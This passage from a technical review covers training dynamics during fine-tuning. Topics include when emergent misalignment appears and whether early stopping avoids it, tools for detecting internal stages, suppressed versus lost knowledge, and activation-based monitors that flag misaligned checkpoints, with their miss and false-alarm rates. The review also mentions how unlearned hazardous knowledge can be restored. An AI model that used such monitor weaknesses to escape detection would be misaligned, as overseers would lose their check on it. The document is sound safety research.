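| Qwen3 235B, seed 100 | 96.6% | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, seed 200 | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3 30B Base, seed 200 | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, seed 200 | 98.5% | 36 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Five of the seven runs could have stopped at a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of the task learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, and that stopping early usually avoids it.

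"Late" here means late relative to learning the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed its last safe checkpoint a fifth of the way through the run, and DeepSeek-V3.1 Base passed its own nine-tenths of the way through. In Qwen3 235B, changing only the seed moved the last safe step from 24 to 12.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final fine-tuned GPT-4o model, so the timing results come only from open models. For GPT-4o, the researchers instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

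### What "safe" means in that study

A checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the control had a p-value of at least 0.05, so a misaligned checkpoint could count as safe if the test failed to detect the misalignment. At the end of training, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base with seed 100 scored 1.34 points below its control, but the p-value was 0.205, so the run counted as unaffected. Qwen3 235B, one of the two consistently affected models, had smaller gaps of 1.02 and 1.21 points.

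The p-values also indicate how large a gap the test could miss. For DeepSeek-V3.1 Base with seed 200, the final gap was 2.29 points with a p-value of 0.010, which implies that gaps below about 1.7 would not have been significant. If the noise was similar at step 36, that "safe" checkpoint could already have had three-quarters of the final misalignment. 720 scores between 0 and 10 would not produce this much noise, so the comparison must have used far fewer, possibly because the researchers excluded some completions involving code.

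Searching backwards also makes misalignment seem to start later than it did. The researchers started from the last checkpoint and worked backwards until they found one without a significant difference. Suppose a model is misaligned at each of the last four checkpoints and the test detects this 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, there is a 59% chance that the test misses misalignment in at least one of the four. Searching forwards for the first significant difference would have the opposite bias if false alarms were common. Plotting the gap at every checkpoint with its confidence interval avoids both biases.

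The timing is also uncertain because the checkpoint spacing is unclear. The paper reports a checkpoint every 5 steps, but no step in the table above is a multiple of 5. All of them are multiples of 4, which would suggest a checkpoint every 4 steps, but other results in the paper list steps 1, 2, 3 and 31. Without the true spacing, readers can't tell how soon after the last safe step misalignment appeared. A difference of a few steps matters because in DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

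Other measures gave a different order of events. The DeepSeek-V3.1 Base run that counted as safe until step 36 was safe only until step 3 when judged by truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and by step 3 the model had learned just 5.9% of the task. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint after step 4. Medical advice is much closer than code to the subject of the test questions.

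The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether the models reorganised internally when misalignment appeared. One follow-up suggests that at least one model had changed earlier. Under three system prompts designed to bring out misalignment, the "safe" version of Qwen3 235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the control. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the safe version was much closer to the control.

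### The local learning coefficient

A general marker of internal stages would help when nobody knows which component to watch. One candidate comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Its local learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the training data pin down a model's weights. Take all the settings near a checkpoint whose loss is within a small amount ε of the checkpoint's own. The volume they fill shrinks with ε, roughly as

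V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. If the loss depends on one weight as w², the allowed values lie between −√ε and √ε, so V = 2ε^½ and λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is ¼. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. And if the loss is (u + v)², λ is ½ even though there are two weights, because only their sum matters. A model that uses more of its weights for precise work will generally have a higher λ.

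Nobody can measure that volume directly in a language model. Researchers instead make many small random changes to the weights, with one force pulling them towards lower loss and another back towards the checkpoint. They then compute

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the altered models − loss of the checkpoint)

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

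Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ̂ while pretraining a two-layer language model with 3 million weights. They placed stage boundaries where the curve briefly levelled off, and then checked what the model had learned in each stage:

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
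| 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common longer sequences and starts using token positions |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The coefficient identified the first four stages without anyone specifying what to look for, and runs with other seeds divided into similar stages. It fell in stage 3, which suggests that the model became simpler, though Hoogland and colleagues don't know how. However, the stages are not sudden jumps, since the two in which the induction circuit formed took 10,500 steps in total, about a fifth of the run.

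### Susceptibilities

The coefficient is a single number for the whole model, so it doesn't show which part changed. A related measure, the susceptibility, links one component to one token in a text. The researcher randomly alters only that component's weights and computes

χ = −Cov(L, ℓ − L)

where L is the model's average loss, ℓ is its loss on that token, and Cov is their covariance across the altered models. A negative χ means that changes which damage the model overall tend to damage this prediction even more, so the component probably helps to make it. A positive χ means the component tends to work against it.

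In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated susceptibilities for all 16 attention heads of the same small model. The susceptibilities for repeated sequences, which induction heads predict, began to change slowly at around step 2,000 and were changing rapidly by step 10,000. The method also revealed a structure for counting spaces that nobody had been looking for.

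Wang and colleagues also compare earlier measurements of the induction circuit. Most of the change in how strongly the heads attend to the right earlier token happened in stage 4, but how well the two layers' heads work together improved gradually from about step 2,000, and faster from about step 8,500. Even the standard example of a phase change looks abrupt on one internal measure and gradual on another, so a claim that a circuit formed suddenly should name the measure.

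### Larger models and fine-tuning

It is less clear how well these tools work on larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested them on all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 1B, using a bracket-matching circuit that had first been identified by intervention. With standard settings, the sampling moved weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. Stronger settings held the weights in place but left almost no information about the loss.

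They therefore limited the changes to a region where predictions stayed the same. The average steepness of the loss around a component then changed along with its causal importance, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 between neighbouring checkpoints. Much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A measure closer to λ generally tracked causal importance across components, but did not track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

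Few studies have used these methods outside pretraining. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) tracked the coefficient in an agent learning to find a path to a goal. The coefficient rose in steps as the agent's errors fell in steps. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applied susceptibilities to reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. A literature search found no study that tracks the coefficient across a language model's fine-tuning checkpoints.

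Estimating λ during fine-tuning requires choices that pretraining studies avoid. The theory defines λ at a minimum of the loss, but a model that has just started fine-tuning is not at a minimum for the new data. Nearby weights may then have a lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. Computing the loss on general text instead reduces this problem but may miss a narrow new behaviour.

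If the researcher varies only the adapter's weights, λ could rise early in every LoRA run because of how those weights start out. LoRA's matrix B starts at zero, so at step 0 the matrix A can take any value without changing the model. Once B is no longer zero, the data constrain A as well. Fine-tuning the same model on harmless data would show how much of the rise to expect.

### Sudden or gradual

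The best evidence of rapid internal change during fine-tuning comes from *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned four models with LoRA on conversations about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They then ran the same 750 prompts through closely spaced early checkpoints, 5 steps apart in the smaller models. Treating each prompt's activation as a point, they measured how the shape of the cloud of points changed between checkpoints. To describe that shape, they used the clusters and loops that appear when points at increasing distances are joined.

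The change came in an early burst that peaked near step 20 in Gemma 3 1B for all three seeds. To check that the timing was real, the researchers shuffled the order of the checkpoints and recalculated how much of the total change fell in the first third of training. The true order gave a higher share than shuffling in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data. In the three base models, refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 2% to 3% throughout, so someone tracking only refusals would have missed the change.

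An early burst isn't necessarily a phase change. A learning rate that rises quickly and then declines would also produce an early burst, and shuffling the checkpoints can't rule out that explanation. The burst was nearly the same for all three kinds of training data, which suggests that it is a general response to fine-tuning. Malhotra and colleagues did not link the burst to any particular component.

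Other evidence of abrupt change relies on accuracy. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) argues that a model learns hard problems abruptly, one at a time, and treats a peak in variance as a sign of a phase transition. But the variance of a right-or-wrong score is p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, so it peaks when accuracy passes 50%, even if accuracy changes smoothly. If the paper's peak arises this way, it doesn't distinguish a sudden change from a steady one.

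The evidence for gradual change is also mostly behavioural. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on several narrow datasets of bad advice and insecure code. In most cases misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell, with some fluctuations and no general threshold. Changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference to misalignment at a given loss. These results fit poorly with the idea that misalignment appears only after the model has learned the task. But a plot against loss shows little about how quickly misalignment rose during training, since a sudden fall in loss would bring a sudden rise in misalignment. In some runs the loss did fall quickly and then level off.

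These studies give good evidence of rapid change early in fine-tuning, and some behaviours appear within a few steps. None of the studies shows a phase change in the stricter sense, which requires a jump in a continuous measure that recurs across seeds and that intervention traces to particular components. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the most promising model to test, because its last safe step was 8 with both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein trained it with LoRA, so saving the adapter at every step from 8 to 16 would take little storage. Measuring the log-odds of a fixed set of misaligned answers at those nine checkpoints would show whether the sharp rise after step 8 is more than a threshold effect.

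## Telling suppressed behaviour from lost knowledge

Fine-tuning can make a behaviour disappear as well as appear. A model that stops writing French may have lost its knowledge of French, or it may still process French well but no longer produce it. Behavioural forgetting is a fall in how often a model produces something it used to produce. Representational forgetting is the loss of the internal information that the behaviour depended on. Output alone doesn't show whether representational forgetting has occurred, because losing the information usually stops the behaviour too.

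### Three measurements

To tell suppressed behaviour from lost knowledge, a researcher can take three measurements at each checkpoint. The first is how often the behaviour occurs in freely sampled text, along with its log-probability, which keeps changing after the rate has reached zero. The second comes from probing the activations, with both a frozen probe and one refitted at that checkpoint. The third tests whether the model can use the old knowledge when it appears in the prompt and is needed for a task the model still performs. In the French example, the researcher could give the model a French passage and measure how well it predicts the next sentence in English. If a relevant passage helps more than an unrelated French one, the model is still extracting meaning from French.

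Testing use in context matters because a probe shows only that information is present. These are the likely readings once the behaviour has disappeared from the output:

| Probe | Use in context | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The behaviour is suppressed and the knowledge is intact |
| Works | Fails | The information is present, but later layers no longer use it |
| Fails | Works | The probe is reading the wrong layer, position or direction |
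| Fails | Fails | The knowledge is probably lost |

### A grammar with known rules

Measuring what a model has lost is hard when nobody knows exactly what it had learned. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, therefore trained small transformers on an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each sentence has 16 tokens and is generated as a tree. One symbol at the top expands into two, each of those expands into two more, and so on through four levels of rules, with level 1 at the bottom. Each level has 24 possible symbols, and each symbol can expand into any of 6, 8 or 10 synonymous pairs, depending on the experiment. No pair has two possible parents, so every valid sentence has exactly one tree.

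After pretraining, the researchers deleted half of each symbol's expansions and fine-tuned the model on sentences that used only the remaining half. Suppose the symbol P can expand into "a b" or "c d", and they delete "c d". The model should stop writing "c d", but the new data doesn't contradict that "c d" means P.

To measure output, they sampled 8,192 sentences at each checkpoint, reconstructed the trees and counted how often the model had used a deleted rule. This share started at about one half. To measure the representation, they took a sentence x, replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym to get x′, and compared the activations at the position where the model predicts the last token:

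q = (1/d) · average of ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′)

Here ĥ is the activation with each of its d coordinates standardised. A q near 1 means the model represents the two versions the same way. A model that ignored the symbol would also score near 1, so the researchers calculated a baseline by swapping in an expansion of a different symbol.

The in-context test used sentences with deleted rules everywhere except on the path from the top of the tree to the last token. A model can predict that token well only if it can interpret the deleted rules around it.

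### Two timescales

Deleted rules soon almost vanished from the output, first at the bottom level and last at the top, while the representation hardly changed. q began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time as the model's predictions from deleted rules in context got worse. A linear probe fitted only on kept rules and tested on deleted ones gave the same result.

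The time needed to suppress a rule depended on its level ℓ and on the number k of rules kept per symbol:

suppression time ∝ k^(ℓ/2)

With four kept rules, the times for levels 1 to 4 are in the ratio 2 : 4 : 8 : 16. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the training signal. A rule high in the tree affects each token only through several further random choices, so deleting it changes the token probabilities less. They calculated that the change shrinks roughly as 1/k^(ℓ/2), which shrinks the initial gradient by the same factor.

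This derivation assumes that fine-tuning only adjusts a linear readout of fixed features. When the researchers trained a linearised version of the network, it matched the real one at level 1 but was slower at higher levels. The derivation therefore explains why the formula fits the data at level 1, but not why it also fits at higher levels.

### Why the learning rate affects them differently

Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large the gradient is. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, a weight travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If its sign fluctuates at random, most of the steps cancel and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance D is therefore

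consistent gradient: t = D/η

random gradient: t = (D/η)²

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at three learning rates (η), the highest ten times the lowest. The time to suppression was proportional to 1/η, as expected if a consistent gradient causes suppression. The time until the representation deteriorated was proportional to 1/η², as expected if accumulated noise causes the deterioration.

Suppose a model stops using a rule after 200 steps and loses its representation of the rule after 200,000. Halving the learning rate doubles the suppression time to 400 steps and quadruples the time it takes to lose the representation to 800,000. Training for twice as many steps at the halved rate would produce the same suppression, but the model would be only half as far towards losing the representation.

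The researchers also tested whether the continuing pressure against deleted rules was destroying the model's representation of them. They changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose logit was more than 8 below the highest, which removed the pressure once the model had suppressed a rule. The deleted rules stopped becoming rarer, but their representation deteriorated on the same schedule as before. This is good evidence that noise caused the deterioration, at least in this grammar.

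### Weight decay and regularisation

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. This pulls the weights towards zero and away from their pretrained values over about 1/(ηλ) steps. When this took less time than noise would have taken to erase the representation, the model lost the representation earlier, but suppression took as long as before.

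An alternative is to pull the weights back towards their pretrained values θ₀:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

A weak pull delayed the loss of the representation, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run of up to 10 million steps. The model still suppressed the deleted rules just as quickly, because suppressing them required only a small change to the weights.

Weight decay probably matters little in short fine-tuning runs. It shrinks weights over a timescale of about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 500,000 steps with a learning rate η of 0.00002 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1. In LoRA, weight decay should instead bring the model back towards its original weights, because it shrinks the added matrices.

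### Relearning as a test

Many researchers test for hidden knowledge by retraining the model and seeing how quickly the behaviour returns. Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout one fine-tuning run and retrained them on the original grammar. Checkpoints from after the behaviour was suppressed but before the representation was lost relearned the rules at levels 2 to 4 much faster than an untrained network learned them. The last checkpoint kept this advantage only at the top level.

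But relearning speed is an imperfect measure of how much knowledge remains. Relearning began to take longer while the linear probe was still almost perfect, because further fine-tuning had kept making the deleted rules less probable, and retraining had to reverse that. At level 1, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence of lost knowledge unless the probe has failed too.

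The speed of relearning also has to be compared with a baseline, since related knowledge may help a model learn something quickly. The best baseline is a model that had the same general training but never had the knowledge in question.

### The same experiment with two languages

To test natural language, Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100.

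The representation was measured by comparing the model's activations for a French sentence with its activations for the same sentence with the middle words shuffled. If the two sets of activations become more similar, the model is encoding less of the sentence's meaning. The similarity rose quickly only after step 100. The model's predictions of English text from French context also worsened later than its French output did.

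Two controls support the conclusion that the model was losing its French. Before about step 100, a relevant French context improved its English predictions as much as an English context did, but this benefit almost disappeared afterwards. When retrained, the checkpoint from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately, while checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had only ever seen English. Results were similar when the model was fine-tuned on French instead, and when French was replaced with Turkish, whose grammar is much less like that of English.

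Even the slow process was fairly fast here. At 64 sequences of 512 tokens per step, 100 steps are about 3.3 million tokens and 1,000 steps are 33 million, or 1% of the pretraining data. Many fine-tuning runs are longer than that. The gap between suppression and loss was also much narrower than in the grammar, and Luo and colleagues didn't repeat the learning-rate test, so something other than noise may have contributed.

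### Forgetting that reverses itself

A model's recall can also collapse and partly return without retraining on the old facts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and fine-tuned it on new people whose biographies overlapped only with set B. Recall of set A dropped quickly, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. When the new biographies overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly from the start.

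They explain the collapse with a small model of memory. All the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, so early training pushes every activation in a common direction that favours those answers. The network then rescales each activation to a fixed length, which shrinks the part that identifies an individual fact. If that part has length 1 and the common shift has length 3, rescaling leaves it with 1/√(1² + 3²), or 32%, of the total length. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, so training reduces it. When the shift falls to 0.5, the individual part recovers to 89% of the total length.

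The small model still had most of the old facts at the lowest point. Among answers from set A's part of the vocabulary, it still ranked the correct one first for most facts. In the transformer, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts, although recall recovered by itself only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers.

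The slow decline has a different explanation here than in the grammar. Palit and colleagues found that old facts drift towards the answers of new facts with similar subjects, which is a consistent push rather than random noise. With Adam, the time until a fact is lost should then be proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, instead of the 1/η² expected from random noise. Repeating a run at two learning rates could show which process dominates.

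### How a feature becomes unreadable

A more detailed account describes what happens to single features. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, treat a feature as a direction d and the computation that uses it as a readout vector r. A feature can become harder to read because it loses capacity or because the readout no longer matches it. They define capacity as

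Cᵢ = (dᵢ · dᵢ)² / Σⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i. If a feature is at right angles to all the others, its capacity is 1. Suppose there are two features of length 1. If one rotates until they are 60° apart, its capacity falls to 0.8. If it then also shrinks to half its length, which Masip and colleagues call fading, its capacity falls to 0.5. Fading has no effect on capacity when features don't overlap.

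A mismatched readout is easier to repair. If the direction d of a feature with no overlap turns by 60° while the readout r stays fixed, the reading r · d halves, but adjusting r restores it completely. Refitting a probe makes the same adjustment.

A linear readout can be perfect even when features are not at right angles, although Masip and colleagues say right angles are required. Two features 60° apart can each be read perfectly if the readout direction r is at right angles to the other feature, but this makes the reading more sensitive to noise. When there are more features than dimensions, not every feature can have a perfect readout.

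Their simplest model shows which features are at risk. Training on a new task changes a feature's direction on average by

Δdᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼSᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

where w is the new task's readout and γⱼ = w · dⱼ is how strongly it uses feature j. Sᵢⱼ is the average product of the strengths of features i and j on the new data, and βᵢ is the average product of feature i's strength and the correct output. If an old feature never fires on the new data, both terms are zero and its direction stays put, though weight decay would still shrink it.

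The worst case in their simulations was a feature that fired on the new data but was useless for the new task. When the tasks shared all their features, the average relative loss on old tasks was 0.36 if those features were uninformative for the new task, 0.33 if they pointed to the opposite answer and 0.21 if they pointed to the same one. Even the 0.21 loss was a readout problem, since refitted probes showed almost no loss. The shared features had grown stronger, while the old readouts were still fitted to their original strength.

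### A vision transformer trained on five tasks

Masip and colleagues then applied these ideas to a six-layer vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. They trained it on five tasks in turn, each with its own classifier and two classes, such as dogs and trucks or cats and cars. They then trained a crosscoder on the checkpoints from the end of each task and tracked the five most important features for each task.

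Accuracy on old tasks fell as training continued, but overlap between features in the penultimate layer stayed fairly stable. The features' directions generally lengthened while the model learned their task and shortened afterwards. The features kept firing on images from later tasks, but contributed differently to the answer. One important feature responded to the image background.

The researchers tested whether the readout had caused the loss of accuracy by building a new classifier from the features' current directions, weighted by their original importance. The new classifier recovered accuracy on the first task but only marginally improved it on the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause.

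That conclusion needs a stronger test. The new classifier could use only what the crosscoder had captured with 192 features, so any information the crosscoder missed would have looked lost. The crosscoder's length penalty may also have exaggerated the fading. Fitting a new linear classifier directly to the activations at each checkpoint would avoid both problems. The pattern also depended on the setup, since overlap increased more and the features' lengths fell less when all five tasks shared one classifier.

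### Where the answer is formed

How well a probe transfers between a language model's checkpoints can depend on the position in the prompt. The authorship probes in *Represented but misread* transferred well at the positions of the text itself but did much worse at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. In the upper third of the network, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in d′ there on average. Probes refitted at the last position recovered much of the information, but in four of the six model families they did worse after post-training on at least one set of texts.

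The good transfer at the text positions is less conclusive than it looks, because 89% of the probe scores for textbook summaries were at the maximum the test could measure, where a moderate loss would not show. Scores for the short chat messages had more room to fall, and the largest loss there was 0.16.

An experiment in the same study separates output from representation more directly. The base version of OLMo 2 7B was fine-tuned with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or together with about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article. Adding the judgments raised d′ on other news articles from −0.30 to 4.28, but lowered it on chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, which is worse than guessing. A refitted probe could still tell whether a person or an AI wrote the chats, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42 in the base model. The model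 had learned to rely on features that indicate AI writing in news but human writing in chats.

Fine-tuning can also help a model answer correctly using information it already represented. When asked whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, the base version of Apertus had a d′ of −0.88, although a probe at the last position was always right. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was always right too. In OLMo 2, whose d′ rose from 0.80 to 3.36, part of the change was in how the model represented the statement. Copying only the statement's activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. A probe that is perfect before and after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the representation stayed the same.

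### An earlier finding: removable wrappers

The idea that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place is several years old. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues built small transformers to count one letter in a string, then fine-tuned them to count another. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so a model could keep its old counting method and add a constant. They called such an addition a wrapper.

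Removing a few weights or neurons often eliminated the wrapper and restored the old behaviour. A linear probe could also recover the old answers, and a few steps of further training brought back the ability. Jain and colleagues found supporting evidence in models trained on simple children's stories, and warned that fine-tuning a model on a harmless task could accidentally remove a wrapper that had made it safe.

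Luo and colleagues' results show that a model has a removable layer over an intact ability only after it has suppressed the behaviour and before it has lost the representation.

Newer unlearning methods make knowledge harder to recover, which is different from deleting it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared methods on models that had all been reduced to about 40% accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Steering and brief retraining then restored the knowledge at different speeds, and strong enough intervention brought some of it back under every method.

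### What two checkpoints can settle

The models before and after fine-tuning are enough to establish that knowledge has survived. If the final model no longer shows a behaviour but can still use the knowledge in context, the behaviour is suppressed, whatever happened in between. Other conclusions need more checkpoints:

| Conclusion | Checkpoints needed |
|---|---|
| The final model still has the knowledge | Start and end |
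| The change in the answer comes from certain positions in the prompt | Start and end |
| The output changed before the representation did | Several, including early ones |
| Recall collapsed and then recovered | Some from during the collapse |
| Accumulated noise destroyed the representation | Several, from runs at different learning rates |

A finding that knowledge survived also applies only to the amount of training tested. In the bilingual model, French was suppressed but quickly recoverable at step 100, and mostly gone at step 1,000.

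Evenly spaced checkpoints suit this question poorly because the two processes can differ in speed by orders of magnitude. With 13 evenly spaced checkpoints over the bilingual model's 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the first after the start would come at step 8,333, long after both changes had begun. Luo and colleagues used about 280 checkpoints in the grammar experiments, with intervals that grew in proportion to the step number.

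The exact scaling laws may not hold outside the grammar. The grammar's fine-tuning data only removed options, whereas most fine-tuning also teaches something new. When Luo and colleagues replaced some rules with new ones, the model first fell back on the rules below the change and then relearned the structure level by level. Their learning rate was also constant, while most fine-tuning runs lower it during training.

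The evidence from larger models is thinner. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python code that used a single style of indentation or string formatting. They found a similar separation between output and representation only in limited cases.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct to answer science questions and found that reinforcement learning disrupted the model's existing circuits less than supervised fine-tuning did, and caused less forgetting. But the model also learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning. Comparing checkpoints with equal scores on the new task would show how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from having learned less.

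## Using internal readings as a warning during training

Researchers usually analyse checkpoints after a run has finished, but developers who take internal readings during training can stop or inspect a run that is going wrong. Behavioural tests can also catch such a run, but they require the model to write answers at every checkpoint and a second model to grade them. An internal reading needs only one pass over a fixed set of prompts, so developers can use it to decide when to run the full behavioural test.

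### From a trajectory to an alarm

Before training, the researcher fixes one or more directions in activation space, such as a direction for harmlessness. At each checkpoint k, they run the same prompts through the model, average the activations into one vector h̄ₖ and project it onto each direction d. The drift since step 0 is

Δsₖ = (h̄ₖ · d − h̄₀ · d) / ‖h̄₀‖

Dividing by the length of the starting activation puts models with small and large activations on a common scale.

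A drift of 0.2 means nothing by itself, so the alarm needs calibration. The researcher fine-tunes the model on several datasets, some harmful and some harmless, and measures the drift and the rate of bad behaviour at many checkpoints. They then fit a regression to predict the rate from the drift. In later runs, a predicted rate above a chosen threshold triggers the behavioural test.

### Trait-space monitoring

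*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm of this kind, built from seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. The trait's direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts. They read all seven directions at a layer where steering with these directions strongly changed the model's answers while keeping them coherent.

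The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, using 1,000 examples per run. Every 10 steps, they read the activations at the last token of 115 neutral prompts, such as a question about how neural networks learn. They calibrated the alarm on insecure code, bad medical advice, maths problems and a mostly harmless set with some harmful requests. They then tested it on risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with negative associations.

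The model at each checkpoint answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. A checkpoint was labeled dangerous if more than 6% of the answers that could be scored were misaligned. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The alarm missed 4 of these (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

That version used a random forest, a regression that averages the measured rates of calibration checkpoints with similar drift. These are the results for several other readings:

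| Reading | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main axis of the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Small sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The main axis is the direction along which the calibration runs differed most in their drift. It points towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking, and explains 78.6% of the variation. But two Llama runs that drifted equally far along it gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. All seven readings together could distinguish the two runs.

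The choice of directions matters more than their number. The honesty direction alone missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, while seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

The result for the sparse autoencoder is weak evidence about the method in general. Nghiem and colleagues gave it only 256 features and trained it for a few seconds on a small sample. They also applied it to the average activation across prompts, although sparse autoencoders normally work on activations from single tokens.

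### How far to trust the error rates

The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 runs, and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. Nghiem and colleagues therefore resampled whole runs to estimate the uncertainty, which gave 95% intervals of 0.4% to 3.6% for missed checkpoints and 0.4% to 4.4% for false flags. These intervals don't cover the risk that the error rates differ on a new kind of data, because the test used only three datasets.

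One of the three, the number sequences, was also easy. These sequences were supposed to cause misalignment but didn't in these models, and they barely moved the activations. They supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints.

The number of false flags depended heavily on the choice of regression. Gradient-boosted trees, a method related to random forests, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 11.6% of safe ones, which came to 29 false flags compared with the random forest's 5. The calibration data gave little reason to prefer the random forest. When the researchers left out one calibration dataset at a time, all the regressions had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on dangerous and safe checkpoints) of 70.5% to 71.7%, and the boosted trees had the highest AUC, so someone choosing by AUC would have picked them.

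The labels are noisy too. A checkpoint is labeled dangerous if at least five of its 72 scored answers are misaligned. A model that gives misaligned answers 4% of the time would get that label in about 16% of tests, and a model that does so 10% of the time would not get it in about 14%. The alarm would be unlikely to have matched the labels so well if many checkpoints had been near the threshold, so its low error rates are mainly evidence that it can separate clear cases.

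Nearly half of the test checkpoints were dangerous, which is probably far more than in ordinary fine-tuning. If only one checkpoint in a hundred were dangerous, then out of 10,000 checkpoints the alarm would flag about 98 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 197 of the 9,900 safe ones, so two alarms in three would be false. This may be acceptable for a screen, because the developer would run about 295 behavioural tests instead of 10,000. At its rates in the table, the persona vector would flag 96 of the dangerous checkpoints and raise about 2,500 false alarms.

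This calculation may overstate how often harmless runs set off the alarm. All five false flags came from runs that became dangerous later, so they were early warnings that the scoring counted as errors. None of the 12 runs that stayed safe set off the alarm. However, all 12 used the number sequences, so the result may not hold for other data. Even for similar data, no alarms in 12 runs is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 22%.

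### How early the alarm came

In 16 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm fired at the first checkpoint above the 6% threshold. It fired earlier in only four runs and later in the other four. On average, it fired 0.4 steps before that checkpoint, with checkpoints 10 steps apart.

All four early alarms occurred during training on financial advice, three in Llama and one in Qwen. The alarm therefore mainly saves the work of testing every checkpoint, and a developer can't rely on it to stop training before misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopping results also point to a need for frequent checkpoints, since misalignment appeared within the first few steps in some of their runs.

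### Harmless training also causes drift

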